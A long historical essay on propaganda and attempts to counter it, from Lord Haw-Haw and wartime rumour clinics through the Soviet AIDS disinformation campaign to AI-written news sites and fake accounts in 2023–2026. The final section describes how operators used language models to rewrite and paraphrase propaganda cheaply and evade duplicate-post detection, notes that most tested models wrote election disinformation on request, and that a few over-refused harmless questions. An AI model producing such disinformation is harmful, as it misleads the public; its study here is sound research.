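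The cheap People's Receiver helped enforce the ban. It had no short-wave band, its dial showed only German stations, and it picked up distant ones poorly. Owners could improve reception by pushing a short piece of wire into the right holes at the back. Rowen thinks more Germans risked listening to foreign stations late in the war, as their own news became less truthful. Nobody could safely have asked them whether they listened, so the law's effect is unknown.

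Italy passed a milder law. In 1941 the penalty for listening to the BBC was two months in jail, a fine of 1,000 lire and the loss of the radio. The fascist government had also set aside 60 million lire in 1940 for jamming stations, which drown out a broadcast by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Yet in a survey in Sicily in the autumn of 1943, 61% of people said they listened to the BBC, on average 18 times a month. The Allies had occupied the island by then and ran the survey, so some people probably said what they thought the army wanted to hear, but bans and jamming clearly had not kept the BBC out.

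Britain did not jam German broadcasts in English, although the War Office asked for jamming in July 1940. The BBC replied that it had only 12 transmitters to Germany's roughly 50, and could block just one of the three channels the NBBS used. Officials had also argued since 1939 that Germany would retaliate, and that Britain had more to lose if both sides jammed, because Germany's rulers had more reason to fear foreign broadcasts. The ministry also worried that listeners at home would conclude that the government was frightened of what the Germans were saying.

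### Answering Lord Haw-Haw

The best-known German broadcasts to Britain came openly from Hamburg and other German stations. A Daily Express journalist nicknamed their announcer "Lord Haw-Haw". The name was later used for several people and finally for William Joyce, a British fascist who had moved to Germany.

British newspapers gave him much of his publicity by urging readers to tune in for a laugh and printing the times and wavelengths. Silvey estimated that 9 million people, about 30% of adults, listened to Hamburg in December 1939. About 16 million typically heard the BBC's nine o'clock news. When a talk followed, 7 million of them stopped listening to the BBC, and 6 million of those switched to Hamburg.

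BBC interviewers asked people whether they had heard any news in English from Germany the day before.

| Survey dates | People asked | Share who had listened |
|---|---|---|
| 6–12 December 1939 | 5,622 | 26.3% |
| 23–29 December 1939 | 5,132 | 20.0% |
| 25 January–1 February 1940 | 6,242 | 26.5% |
| 25 February–2 March 1940 | 5,435 | 16.9% |
| 31 March–6 April 1940 | 5,385 | 15.7% |

Silvey's surveys found little sign that Haw-Haw had persuaded anyone. Regular listeners were somewhat more likely than others to think that America or big business would gain from the war, but they were also more interested in politics and more likely to listen to the BBC news. Silvey thought that most of them would have held the same opinions even if Hamburg had never broadcast in English.

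Many people who wrote to the authorities in alarm were worried about others, such as their servants, their charwoman or the soldiers under their command, an example of the third-person effect. General Sir Frederick Pile reported that when someone tuned in to Haw-Haw, his men gathered round the wireless and then went back to their games "without comment".

The BBC decided to compete with Haw-Haw for listeners rather than argue with him. It scheduled popular entertainers after the nine o'clock news, and from February 1940 it broadcast a weekly commentary, later called *Postscript*, to keep people from switching to Hamburg at 9.15. The first speaker, the lawyer Norman Birkett, understood that his job was to answer German propaganda without saying so. J. B. Priestley, who followed him, became the BBC's second most popular speaker, after Churchill. Talks that attacked Haw-Haw by name were poorly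 received, and the head of a company that relayed radio programmes in Yorkshire said that customers always asked for Haw-Haw after hearing one.

The audience fell by about ten points between late January and early April 1940, far too much to be chance. Birkett's first talks came at the right time to explain part of the fall, but the novelty of hearing the enemy was also wearing off, and there was no comparison group of listeners who went without the new programmes. Priestley's talks began only in June, too late to explain the fall that the surveys measured. By July, Silvey judged from the replies of 200 local correspondents that listening had become rare because people now felt revulsion towards Haw-Haw and thought it unpatriotic to tune in.

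Doherty doubts both the high listening figures for 1939 and the lower ones that followed. In 1939 listening to Haw-Haw was fashionable, so people may have claimed to do it when they did not. After the fall of France they had good reason to hide it, and Silvey himself admitted in 1941 that there was "a flavour of sin" about enemy broadcasts. The audience therefore probably shrank less than the figures suggest.

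The audience also seems to have come back whenever British news was slow or hard to believe. During the bombing of late 1940, the government often refused to name the towns that had been hit, and official accounts of the damage in Coventry and Birmingham contradicted what local people could see. The ministry's morale reports recorded more listening to German radio in almost every region, though four-fifths of the 1,250 correspondents the BBC asked around the end of the year had noticed no increase. Poor BBC reception was also partly to blame.

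Rumours spread that Haw-Haw had threatened particular towns, factories and schools, or knew that a local clock was slow. Very few of these came from any German broadcast. Frightened people made up threats and credited them to him, which gave German radio an unearned reputation for knowing everything.

Listening to German broadcasts seems to have risen again in the spring of 1941, when the BBC said little about the British evacuation of Greece. The ministry's staff thought the broadcasts had gained listeners because they were fuller and faster than British ones, though people still trusted them less. In May several chief constables blamed the "unimaginative tardiness" of British news, and the ministry's report concluded that only quicker and fuller explanations would bring listeners back.

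## Public warnings, laws and official exposure, 1936–1992

The BBC countered Lord Haw-Haw by offering listeners better programmes. Others attacked false propaganda directly by teaching the public to recognise it, correcting it in newspapers, trying to outlaw it, or naming the government behind it. Few measured the results. The clearest success came in the 1980s, when a part-time committee in Washington exposed a Soviet lie about AIDS and Moscow backed down, although it had other reasons to do so.

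### Seven devices

In 1937 Clyde Miller, who taught at Teachers College in New York, founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis with the Boston department-store owner Edward Filene and the scientist Kirtley Mather. Miller had firsthand experience of propaganda from the First World War, when he wrote patriotic columns as a newspaper reporter and joined volunteer spy hunts.

The best known of the Institute's bulletins to schools and study groups listed seven propaganda devices. Name calling gives an opponent a bad label, and a glittering generality ties a cause to a word such as "freedom". Transfer borrows the prestige of a flag or a church, and a testimonial borrows that of a famous person. A "plain folks" speaker pretends to be ordinary, and a bandwagon speaker claims that everyone is joining in. Card stacking means selecting or inventing facts to favour one side.

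The list was easy to teach, but it described rhetorical devices, most of which honest speakers also use. A student who knew the list could have found several of them in Roosevelt's October 1941 speech about the South America map, but it would not have helped him discover that the British had forged the map.

The Institute suspended its work in early 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its directors said that in wartime people could misunderstand a dispassionate analysis of every side's propaganda, and the government's opponents could misuse it. They may have been right, but the Institute stopped teaching just as its pupils were about to meet the most propaganda. Nobody had tested whether the teaching made pupils harder to fool, so its value is unproven.

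### Rumour clinics

In March 1942 the Boston Herald began a Sunday column called the "Rumor Clinic", which printed rumours and refuted them. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the rumours going round included claims that the liner Queen Mary had sunk off Boston with great loss of life, and that a troopship carried no Jewish soldiers because the army had exempted them all from overseas duty.

New England Historical Society's *The Boston Herald Rumor Clinic of World War II* describes the organisation behind the column, a Massachusetts state research office run by Robert Knapp, a student of the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport. The office supervised 300 volunteer "morale wardens", including bartenders, waitresses and insurance salesmen, who reported rumours they heard. Readers also sent in rumours, and had to sign their names. By the third week, the clinic had more rumours than it could analyse,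 according to Mind Hacks' *The World War Two rumour labs* (2010).

Most of this material owed little to German or Japanese propaganda. Knapp sorted more than a thousand wartime rumours and found that about two-thirds expressed hostility to some group, such as Jews, Black Americans or the British. American soldiers had started the obscene stories about women in the army. The public was inventing much of this itself, as British people had invented threats and attributed them to Haw-Haw.

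Federal officials disliked the clinics because they thought that even printing a rumour would spread it, according to Neatorama's *“Rumor Clinics” Battled Disinformation in World War II* (2024). The psychologists Floyd Allport, Gordon's brother, and Milton Lepkin tested both views in Syracuse, New York, in a study they published in 1945. They asked adults whether they had heard each of a set of rumours about waste and special privilege, and whether they believed it. Regular readers of a rumour clinic believed the rumours somewhat less than other people did, but people who choose to read a column debunking rumours are probably sceptical to begin with.

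Allport and Lepkin also found that people were more likely to believe a rumour if they had heard it before. This gives the federal officials some support, though a clinic printed the rumour together with its refutation, which is different from hearing the rumour alone. Settling the question would have required giving the column to some people at random and keeping it from others. On this evidence, the clinics look only mildly useful.

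### Testing films on soldiers

The US Army did run experiments of that kind on its own propaganda, using *Why We Fight*, Frank Capra's film series explaining the war to recruits. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, psychologists working for the army, showed a film to some companies and not to others, then gave both groups an anonymous questionnaire that seemed unrelated to it. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, they also asked men what they thought of the films, but their main purpose was to measure effects by controlled comparison.

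The men learned facts well from the films. Of those who had seen *The Battle of Britain*, 78% knew why the German air force had failed to destroy British aircraft on the ground, compared with 21% of those who had not. The film had less effect on opinions about the events it covered, and it barely changed readiness to fight, though increasing that readiness was the army's real purpose.

Men questioned nine weeks after a film had forgotten much of what it taught, but some of their opinions had moved further towards it than those of men questioned after five days. A single test soon after a warning or correction can therefore overstate or understate its lasting effect.

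In early 1945 the same researchers tested whether mentioning the other side's arguments makes a talk more persuasive. Two radio talks argued that the war against Japan would last at least two more years. One gave only the reasons for this view, and the other also addressed reasons to expect a quick victory. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints the study. The two talks were about equally persuasive overall, but with different kinds of men. The table shows the share of men who moved towards the speaker's view, minus the share who moved away.

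| Group of soldiers | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| Already expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
| Expected a short war | 36% | 48% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

A government correcting a lie mostly wants to reach the people who believe it, and those people resemble the men in the second row. This evidence suggests that the government should state the lie's best arguments and answer them. The British government did the opposite when it refused to name bombed towns and left listeners to get the details from Hamburg's broadcasts.

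Lumsdaine and Irving Janis found in 1953 that the two-sided talk also held up better against later counterarguments. They played high-school students a one-sided or two-sided programme arguing that the Soviet Union could not soon build many atomic bombs, and a week later gave some of them the opposite case. Among students who heard that case, the net gain from the original programme fell to 2% for those who had first heard one side, but was still 61% for those who had heard both.

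### Inoculation

William McGuire, an American psychologist, turned this finding into a theory in the early 1960s. He compared an unchallenged belief to a body that has never met a germ. Like a vaccine, a weak attack on the belief, presented with its refutation, should help people resist a stronger attack later. With Demetrios Papageorgis he tested beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale, agreement averaged 12.6 without an attack and 6.6 after one. Among people who had first read arguments for the belief, agreement after an attack averaged only 7.4, compared with 10.3 among those who had first read weak objections and answers to them.

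Modern versions warn people about manipulation techniques because nobody can predict every lie. They revive the approach of the Institute's list of devices, but researchers now test them against control groups. In a field study published in 2025, Sander van der Linden and colleagues showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to about 376,000 Instagram users in Britain. In a quiz, those who had seen it were 21 percentage points more likely than a control group to recognise the technique in a headline, and the advantage lasted five months. But the results included only users who chose to answer the quiz, the same weakness as in Syracuse.

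Maertens and colleagues, also in 2025, ran five experiments with a total of 11,759 people. Written and video warnings could still work after a month, while the effect of online games faded sooner. Reminders helped, mainly by strengthening people's memory of the lesson.

The main dispute is whether inoculation teaches people to tell true reports from false ones or only makes them more suspicious. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier tests of inoculation games and found that players had become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, but no better at telling them apart. That would be harmful in a war, when true reports can sound like old lies, as reports of the Holocaust did to officials who remembered the corpse factory story.

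Inoculation has better evidence than any other form of public warning from this period, but most of that evidence is about spotting tricks in headlines. A calmly narrated film of a battle that never happened may contain no such trick, in which case the viewer's best defence is to find out where the film came from.

### A treaty, a register and a trial

In September 1936, members of the League of Nations agreed a convention on broadcasting in the cause of peace, hoping that law could do what warnings could not. They promised to stop broadcasts that incited war or unrest in one another's territory. They also promised not to transmit statements that they knew, or ought to have known, were false and likely to harm international understanding, and to correct any they did transmit as soon as possible.

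Germany, Italy and Japan never joined the convention, which came into force in 1938, a year before the war. It had no visible effect on radio propaganda. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1983, the year the AIDS story first appeared in an Indian newspaper. The United States had never joined, so it could not complain under the convention when Radio Moscow broadcast the story.

The American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 had a narrower aim. Congress passed it after an investigation of Nazi propaganda in the United States. The act lets people say what they like for a foreign government but requires them to register and disclose whom they work for. It thus tries to turn secret ("black") propaganda into open ("white") propaganda.

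The act's best-known wartime target was George Sylvester Viereck, a paid German publicist who used congressmen's free postage to distribute isolationist speeches. A jury convicted him in 1942 of hiding much of this work from the register. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 1943 because the law at the time did not clearly require him to report work he did on his own account. A second jury convicted him later that year, but by then the United States had been at war with Germany for more than a year and the isolationists had already lost the argument.

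Prosecutors rarely used the law. The Justice Department's inspector general counted only seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015. The registration requirement can make hidden sponsorship riskier for people living in the United States, but not for an editor in Delhi.

The Nuremberg case against Hans Fritzsche tested whether a court could punish wartime lying itself. Fritzsche had run the radio division of Goebbels's ministry and was one of Germany's best-known broadcasters. The tribunal acquitted him on 1 October 1946, over the Soviet judge's dissent. It found that he had sometimes spread false news but did not find that he had known it was false. For example, he had told listeners that no German submarine was near the British liner Athenia when it sank in 1939. A German submarine had sunk it, but the navy had misinformed him. The judges also found that he had not intended to incite Germans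 to commit atrocities. A German court later sentenced him to nine years in a labour camp, and he was free by 1950.

The acquittal was probably right on the evidence, and it shows why the law deters so few fabricators. Propaganda ministries pass false reports down a chain, and most people in it can truthfully say they got the reports from someone else. The charge would have been just as hard to prove against most of the editors who printed the corpse factory story.

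### A committee without a budget

The Reagan administration set up the Active Measures Working Group in 1981. "Active measures" was the Soviet term for influence operations, usually deceptive ones such as forgeries, planted articles and front organisations. The State Department chaired the group, and members came from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the United States Information Agency (USIA), which handled American publicity abroad. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) puts its size at fewer than 20 people, all part-time. The group had no budget of its own, and a public report cost a few thousand dollars to produce.

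The group asked embassies to report suspicious documents, analysed them and published the results. It kept mainly to cases it could prove with evidence that the intelligence agencies would let it release. Some members wanted a much wider political war against Moscow, but the two most effective leaders, the diplomat Dennis Kux and the political scientist Kathleen Bailey, refused in order to protect the group's credibility, since one false accusation would have let the Soviets dismiss the rest.

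In 1986 journalists received a letter in which a USIA official seemed to propose spreading exaggerated death tolls from the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) explains that the forger had taken the letterhead and signature from a genuine letter on another subject. The Americans had given a Czechoslovak diplomat a copy of that letter with a mark that appeared on no other copy. The forgery carried the same mark, and the diplomat later admitted that he had sent his copy to Prague. Most forgeries did not offer evidence this strong, so the group checked them for wrong formats, odd English and outdated official titles.

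A quick response sometimes mattered as much as proof. Before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, threats against African athletes appeared in the Ku Klux Klan's name. The U.S. Active Measures Working Group identified them as Soviet forgeries, American diplomats reassured the governments concerned, and no African country withdrew its team. Perhaps none would have withdrawn anyway, but for most countermeasures there is not even this much evidence about what people did.

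### The AIDS story

On 17 July 1983 Patriot, a pro-Soviet newspaper in Delhi, printed a letter from an unnamed "well-known American scientist" claiming that the US military had made the AIDS virus in biological weapons experiments. Patriot sold about 35,000 copies, and according to a KGB defector, the agency had founded it to publish such material. The letter had little effect until October 1985, when the Soviet weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta repeated the charge and cited Patriot as its source. Charteris had boasted of using much the same trick with his corpse picture and the Shanghai newspaper.

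The KGB's role is now beyond reasonable doubt. Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* publishes a telegram of 7 September 1985 in which the KGB told Bulgarian intelligence that it was spreading the story and asked for help. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, joined the campaign under the code name "Denver". The campaign's expert was Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Berlin. He and his wife Lilli argued that scientists at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland, had spliced together a sheep virus and a human one. Segal always said he had begun this work on his own initiative.

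The group's scientists answered that nobody had cloned either of Segal's two viruses before 1983, six years after he said the Americans had combined them. Researchers had also found signs of HIV in African blood samples from long before genetic engineering existed. Even the Soviet Union's leading AIDS expert, Viktor Zhdanov, called the question ridiculous when a reporter asked him in 1986 whether the Americans had made the virus. He added, "Perhaps it was the Martians."

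The story still spread faster than the refutations. The Sunday Express in London interviewed Segal on 26 October 1986, and The Times refuted him five days later. A Spanish magazine used the interview anyway in November. An Argentine daily copied the Spanish article on 1 February 1987, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported it as an Argentine discovery. A Nigerian newspaper ran the TASS report on 7 February, the same day the Argentine paper printed its retraction. In 1987 the story appeared in more than 80 countries and 30 languages.

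Moscow paid for distribution. TASS had offices in 66 developing countries, where many newspapers could not afford Western agencies, and Soviet officials paid some papers and journalists to print material. American diplomats had to visit editors one at a time. Many editors had not known where the story came from and printed corrections. Even the Moroccan Communist Party's newspaper published a full refutation 16 days after it had carried the false story.

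### Why Moscow backed down

The Soviet press kept repeating the charge for two years despite its exposure. The American ambassador in Moscow wrote letters of protest to two newspapers, which neither printed nor answered them. Between January and June 1987 Soviet media repeated the charge at least 32 times. That year the KGB told the Bulgarians that the campaign had spread its version widely, so it thought the campaign was succeeding.

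In April 1987 American health officials told a Soviet delegation that the two countries could not collaborate on AIDS research while the campaign continued. The Soviet Union had only recently admitted that it had AIDS cases, and was opening laboratories to test for the virus. In August the group finished its second annual report, which gave a chapter to the AIDS story. In October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, held up a heavily underlined copy in front of George Shultz, the secretary of state, and accused the Americans of "nourishing hatred". Shultz had not read the report, but he refused to apologise and called the AIDS claims "bum dope". East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) dates this exchange to 23 October.

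A week later the Soviet newspaper Izvestiya published an article in which two Soviet scientists denied that AIDS was man-made. Gorbachev told the head of the USIA that there would be no more disinformation. In 1988 the two governments set up regular meetings and a fax link for complaints about false stories.

Schoen and Lamb credit the group with speeding up a decision that Gorbachev might have reached without it. That seems fair, and their study is careful about the politics, but it relies partly on interviews with former members, who had reason to remember the episode fondly. Their claim that the group helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union is much weaker. They estimate that the Soviet Union spent $3 billion to $4 billion a year on such operations at the start of the decade, and cite insiders who thought spending had grown three to five times by the end. If so, exposure may have made lying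 more expensive, or Moscow may have thought it was worth more money. The number of forgeries the group detected also rose, from 4 in 1980 to 12 in 1983, which could reflect more forging or better detection.

The committee's small size helped because its few experts knew the material well and stayed for years. Because they checked their evidence, Shultz could stand by a report he had not read, and Gorbachev's staff could not find a serious error in it. But the committee's staff had been publishing sound evidence since 1981 without stopping the forgeries. The difference by 1987 was that Gorbachev wanted things from Washington, including help with an epidemic and an arms treaty, which he signed that December.

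In the formula, Gorbachev's wishes raised L, the loss a government suffers when it is exposed. He needed his adversaries to believe his promises about missiles, as Hitler had not at the time of Gleiwitz, so being caught in a lie about a virus was damaging. An equally good committee would probably have achieved much less against a government that wanted nothing from its accusers.

The retreat was also incomplete, as the KGB turned to other stories, including one that Americans were butchering Latin American children for their organs. Russia's foreign intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's part in the AIDS campaign only in 1992. By then the group had withered, after Shultz lost patience with its reports and the Soviet Union collapsed. The USIA published the last report that June, and the American government had little left in place to counter disinformation when the problem returned. It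 repeated this pattern when it cut its counter-disinformation offices in 2025.

### People who went on believing it

Nobody surveyed foreign opinion before and after the group's work, so its effect on belief is unknown. But the story kept circulating after its makers retracted it. In the MIT Press Reader interview *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, the historian Douglas Selvage says that Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, came to believe AIDS conspiracy theories he had found on the internet, including the one about Fort Detrick. Mbeki's government delayed effective treatment, which by one estimate contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths.

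The KGB was only partly to blame for this. Some gay Americans had accused their government of making the virus as early as 1983, and Black Americans had good reason to distrust health officials who had left syphilis patients untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study. The KGB added a place name, Fort Detrick, to these existing suspicions, which makes its influence unusually easy to trace. In February 2018, the French service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, was still citing Segal on Fort Detrick.

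## AI-written news sites and fake accounts, 2023–2026

In 1983 the KGB placed its AIDS story in a real Delhi newspaper, but forty years later Russian operators created their own outlet, DCWeekly.org, which looked like an American news site. They built it from a ready-made template, made up its journalists and filled it with articles copied from other outlets. On 20 September 2023 they stopped copying the articles word for word and began rewriting them with an AI language model.

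Researchers were able to compare one operation before and after it adopted AI. It published far more articles afterwards, and they were about as persuasive as the old ones, but nobody knows whether more people read them. Later operations suggest that AI has made propaganda much cheaper to write but has helped less in reaching an audience.

### One site before and after AI

DCWeekly existed to make invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, look like American journalism. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen in *Generative propaganda*. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought several luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The operators used AI mainly for the rest of the site, which served as cover, like the music and accurate news on Sefton Delmer's secret radio stations.

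At first the operators mostly copied articles from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and replaced the source's name with their own. After switching to a language model, they drew on Fox News and Russian state media and used the model to give each piece a slant. The published articles sometimes contained traces of the model's instructions. One carried a note that it favoured Republicans and Donald Trump. Another, from the first day, included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 model had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News. The operators also had the model score stories for importance, presumably to help them choose which to publish.

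Wack and colleagues downloaded nearly everything on the site before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Between April and November the operators published 22,889 articles, or about 94 a day. After the switch to AI, they published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. They had cut back sharply in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain. The slowdown may also mean they were reorganising, in which case new staff or money could explain some of the increase.

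The average article also mixed more topics. Average topic diversity, which is zero for an article wholly about one topic, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This does not necessarily mean that the site covered more subjects. A separate test, which is easier to interpret, scored how clearly each text was about a given subject. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and of the war that began in Israel and Gaza that October. The operators may have wanted more crime stories, or the increase may have come from a change of sources.

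To test persuasion, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Both the copied and the AI-written articles substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. This is a respectable result for the AI, because partisan journalists and professional propagandists wrote the copied articles.

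The study covers only one site, DCWeekly, and had no access to its operating costs. It counted the site's articles but not its readers. Survey participants read the articles they are given, but few Americans may ever have opened DCWeekly's rewritten stories about crime.

### The cost of writing a post

In 2023, Musser estimated the labor cost of human-written propaganda, for short social media posts rather than articles, by dividing a propagandist's hourly pay by the number of posts written in an hour. Press reports on Russian operations put pay at roughly $1.40 to $9.50 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour. Over those ranges, the average cost is $0.44 a post.

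With AI, the same person reviews drafts instead of writing them, and does it α times as fast. Each draft also costs a small amount of computing, IC, and only a share p of the drafts is good enough to use. AI saves money when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Suppose a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, computing costs $0.01 a draft, and half the drafts are usable. Reviewing a draft costs $0.44 / 5, or about $0.09, and computing brings that to about $0.10. A usable post takes two drafts on average, so it costs about $0.20, less than half the $0.44 it costs to write one by hand.

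Computing is such a small part of the cost that AI saves money roughly when α > 1/p, where α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write one, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, only about one draft in five has to be usable. Averaged over Musser's range of assumptions, AI saved money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable.

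In 2023 it was unclear whether the drafts would be good enough, but for short posts that is no longer in doubt. Computing was already getting cheaper then. GPT-3.5 cost a thirtieth as much as OpenAI's best model, so one cent bought about 125 short drafts. At that price or lower, an AI agent can write a post, check it and rewrite it several times for a cent. The last two rows of the table assume that an agent does this and that nine posts in ten are usable. They also assume that a person either glances at the posts 50 times as fast as he could write them or does not look at them at all.

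| Illustrative case | Cost per usable post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| 2023 model, careful review | $0.20 | $2.0 million |
| 2026 agent, quick review | $0.02 | $0.2 million |
| 2026 agent, no review | $0.01 | $0.1 million |

Ten million posts is a realistic number for a government. Musser estimates from Twitter's public data that operations linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted at least 15 million times by the end of 2021, although some were already heavily automated. Writing that many posts by hand would cost about as much as a few advertising campaigns, and existing models already provide nearly all of the possible saving. A perfect, free model could save the last operator in the table only another $100,000.

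Musser's model leaves out the cost of accounts and distribution, and he notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing for it. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran fake American accounts during the 2016 election, had much to pay for besides writing. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency had a team of 400 people who, at its peak, put out almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups. By one estimate, it reached 126 million people on Facebook.

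Those figures look odd given the five or six posts an hour that the agency expected of its Twitter staff in 2014. At that rate, five people could write 1,000 posts in a 40-hour week. Either the count misses most of what the staff wrote, or most of them were doing something else. DCWeekly's totals suggest it was also publishing more than 1,000 articles a week by the autumn of 2023, presumably with far fewer people, but there is no sign that its audience was anywhere near as large as the agency's. Researchers still disagree about how much difference even the agency made.

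### Whether readers believe AI text

The most often cited experiment on AI propaganda is now dated, since it was run in December 2021 with GPT-3. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with claims from six real Russian or Iranian propaganda articles, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the American border wall. Agreement was 24.4% among those who read no article, 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda, and 43.5% among those who read a version by GPT-3. Agreement rose to 52.7% when a person improved the instructions to GPT-3 and picked the best of three versions.

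GPT-3 was a weak model by current standards, so these numbers are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what AI can do. The DCWeekly survey used the same design with articles that an active influence operation had published, and its results were similar.

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested repetition, which is a better match for how social media campaigns work. It used posts from two American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other promoting a conspiracy film about Covid. Some of the 1,200 participants saw the same post repeated word for word, a method troll accounts have long used, and others saw versions paraphrased by ChatGPT. Neither made participants overall more likely to believe the claims. The paraphrased posts made people think more of the public agreed with the false story,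 while the copied ones had no clear effect. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that paraphrasing works better.

Copying posts made people less willing to share them, but paraphrasing with AI avoided this problem, and the best software for detecting AI text failed to recognise the paraphrased posts. Platforms have caught many fake networks by searching for identical posts, and AI lets the networks word each post differently.

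People do no better than the software at recognizing AI-written disinformation. Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 participants to tell election disinformation written by 13 AI models, released up to April 2024, from disinformation written by people. With nearly all the models released since 2022, participants failed more than half the time, and they rated two models' output as human more often than they rated human writing as human. Most of the models wrote the disinformation when asked. The few that refused also refused harmless questions about elections.

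Conversations with chatbots may persuade people more than posts do. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand 2026), the psychologist David Rand describes experiments in which talking to a chatbot shifted which candidate voters preferred. He has also found that chatbots can lastingly weaken belief in conspiracy theories by giving evidence against them, so the same method could help correct lies.

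AI text is about as convincing as human propaganda and much cheaper to produce. But all these experiments measure the share of readers who believe a message (s in the formula) among people who agreed to read it, so they cannot show how many people would come across it on their own.

### How many real people the operations reached

AI companies have the best view of these operations because propagandists use their products. In 2024 Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of influence operations, told reporters that such operations still had "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (Michigan Public, 2024). Few real people replied to the operations' posts, and some of those who did called them fake.

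OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and does not spread. A Category 2 operation uses several platforms but gets almost no response, and there are signs that a Category 3 operation has reached real audiences. Operations rate higher if their claims get into the news or provoke a public reaction. In a Chinese operation that OpenAI put in Category 2, the only replies to a post often came from the operators' other accounts. Another Chinese network falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, and OpenAI found no sign that the claim had spread beyond X.

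Even large view counts can be misleading. A network known as Stop News used an AI newsreader in videos that had about 255,000 views on YouTube by August 2025. But OpenAI found that the network's main X account had 172 followers and no post with more than four reposts, and that nobody seemed to have shared the videos or cited them in the press.

The clearest evidence on what drives reach comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes a batch of AI-written posts, some of which got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. The same people had produced them all with the same software, so the writing is unlikely to explain the gap. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seems to have mattered most.

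Another Russian operation tried to look respectable. The International Burke Institute claimed to be a group of experts based in Israel, listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among them, and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied. One page called Germany's "traffic light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), most posts promoting the institute had few views, and the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3.

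In October 2026 OpenAI reported its first Category 5 operation. In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, it named a Russian group "Dark Clark". The group seems to have controlled the Social Research Center, a think tank in Latin America, through an invented director called Mia Clark. The centre's local staff did real research and apparently did not know who employed them. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that nobody had previously linked Russia to some of the campaigns OpenAI described.

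The group's fakes had effects outside social media. In Bolivia, it released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny the claim. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (Johnson, 2026) also describes a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians.

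In Peru, the operators claimed to have sent schools an email, supposedly from Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory still causes friction between Ukraine and Poland. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to the news. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Most of what they asked ChatGPT to write was reports to their boss.

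An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time placed almost 100 articles about the war with the United States in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, under seven invented bylines. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators also posted batches of AI comments on social media, which got almost no replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

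The Iranian articles are the best evidence that AI can help with reach as well as writing. The operation used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the emails that pitched them to editors. Darren Linvill of Clemson, who also worked on the DCWeekly study, thinks ChatGPT made the English authentic enough for real outlets to accept. But the articles still reached readers through those outlets, as the AIDS story had through Patriot and the newspapers that copied it. OpenAI has exposed 30 operations in two and a half years and finds that those getting into real media tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts.

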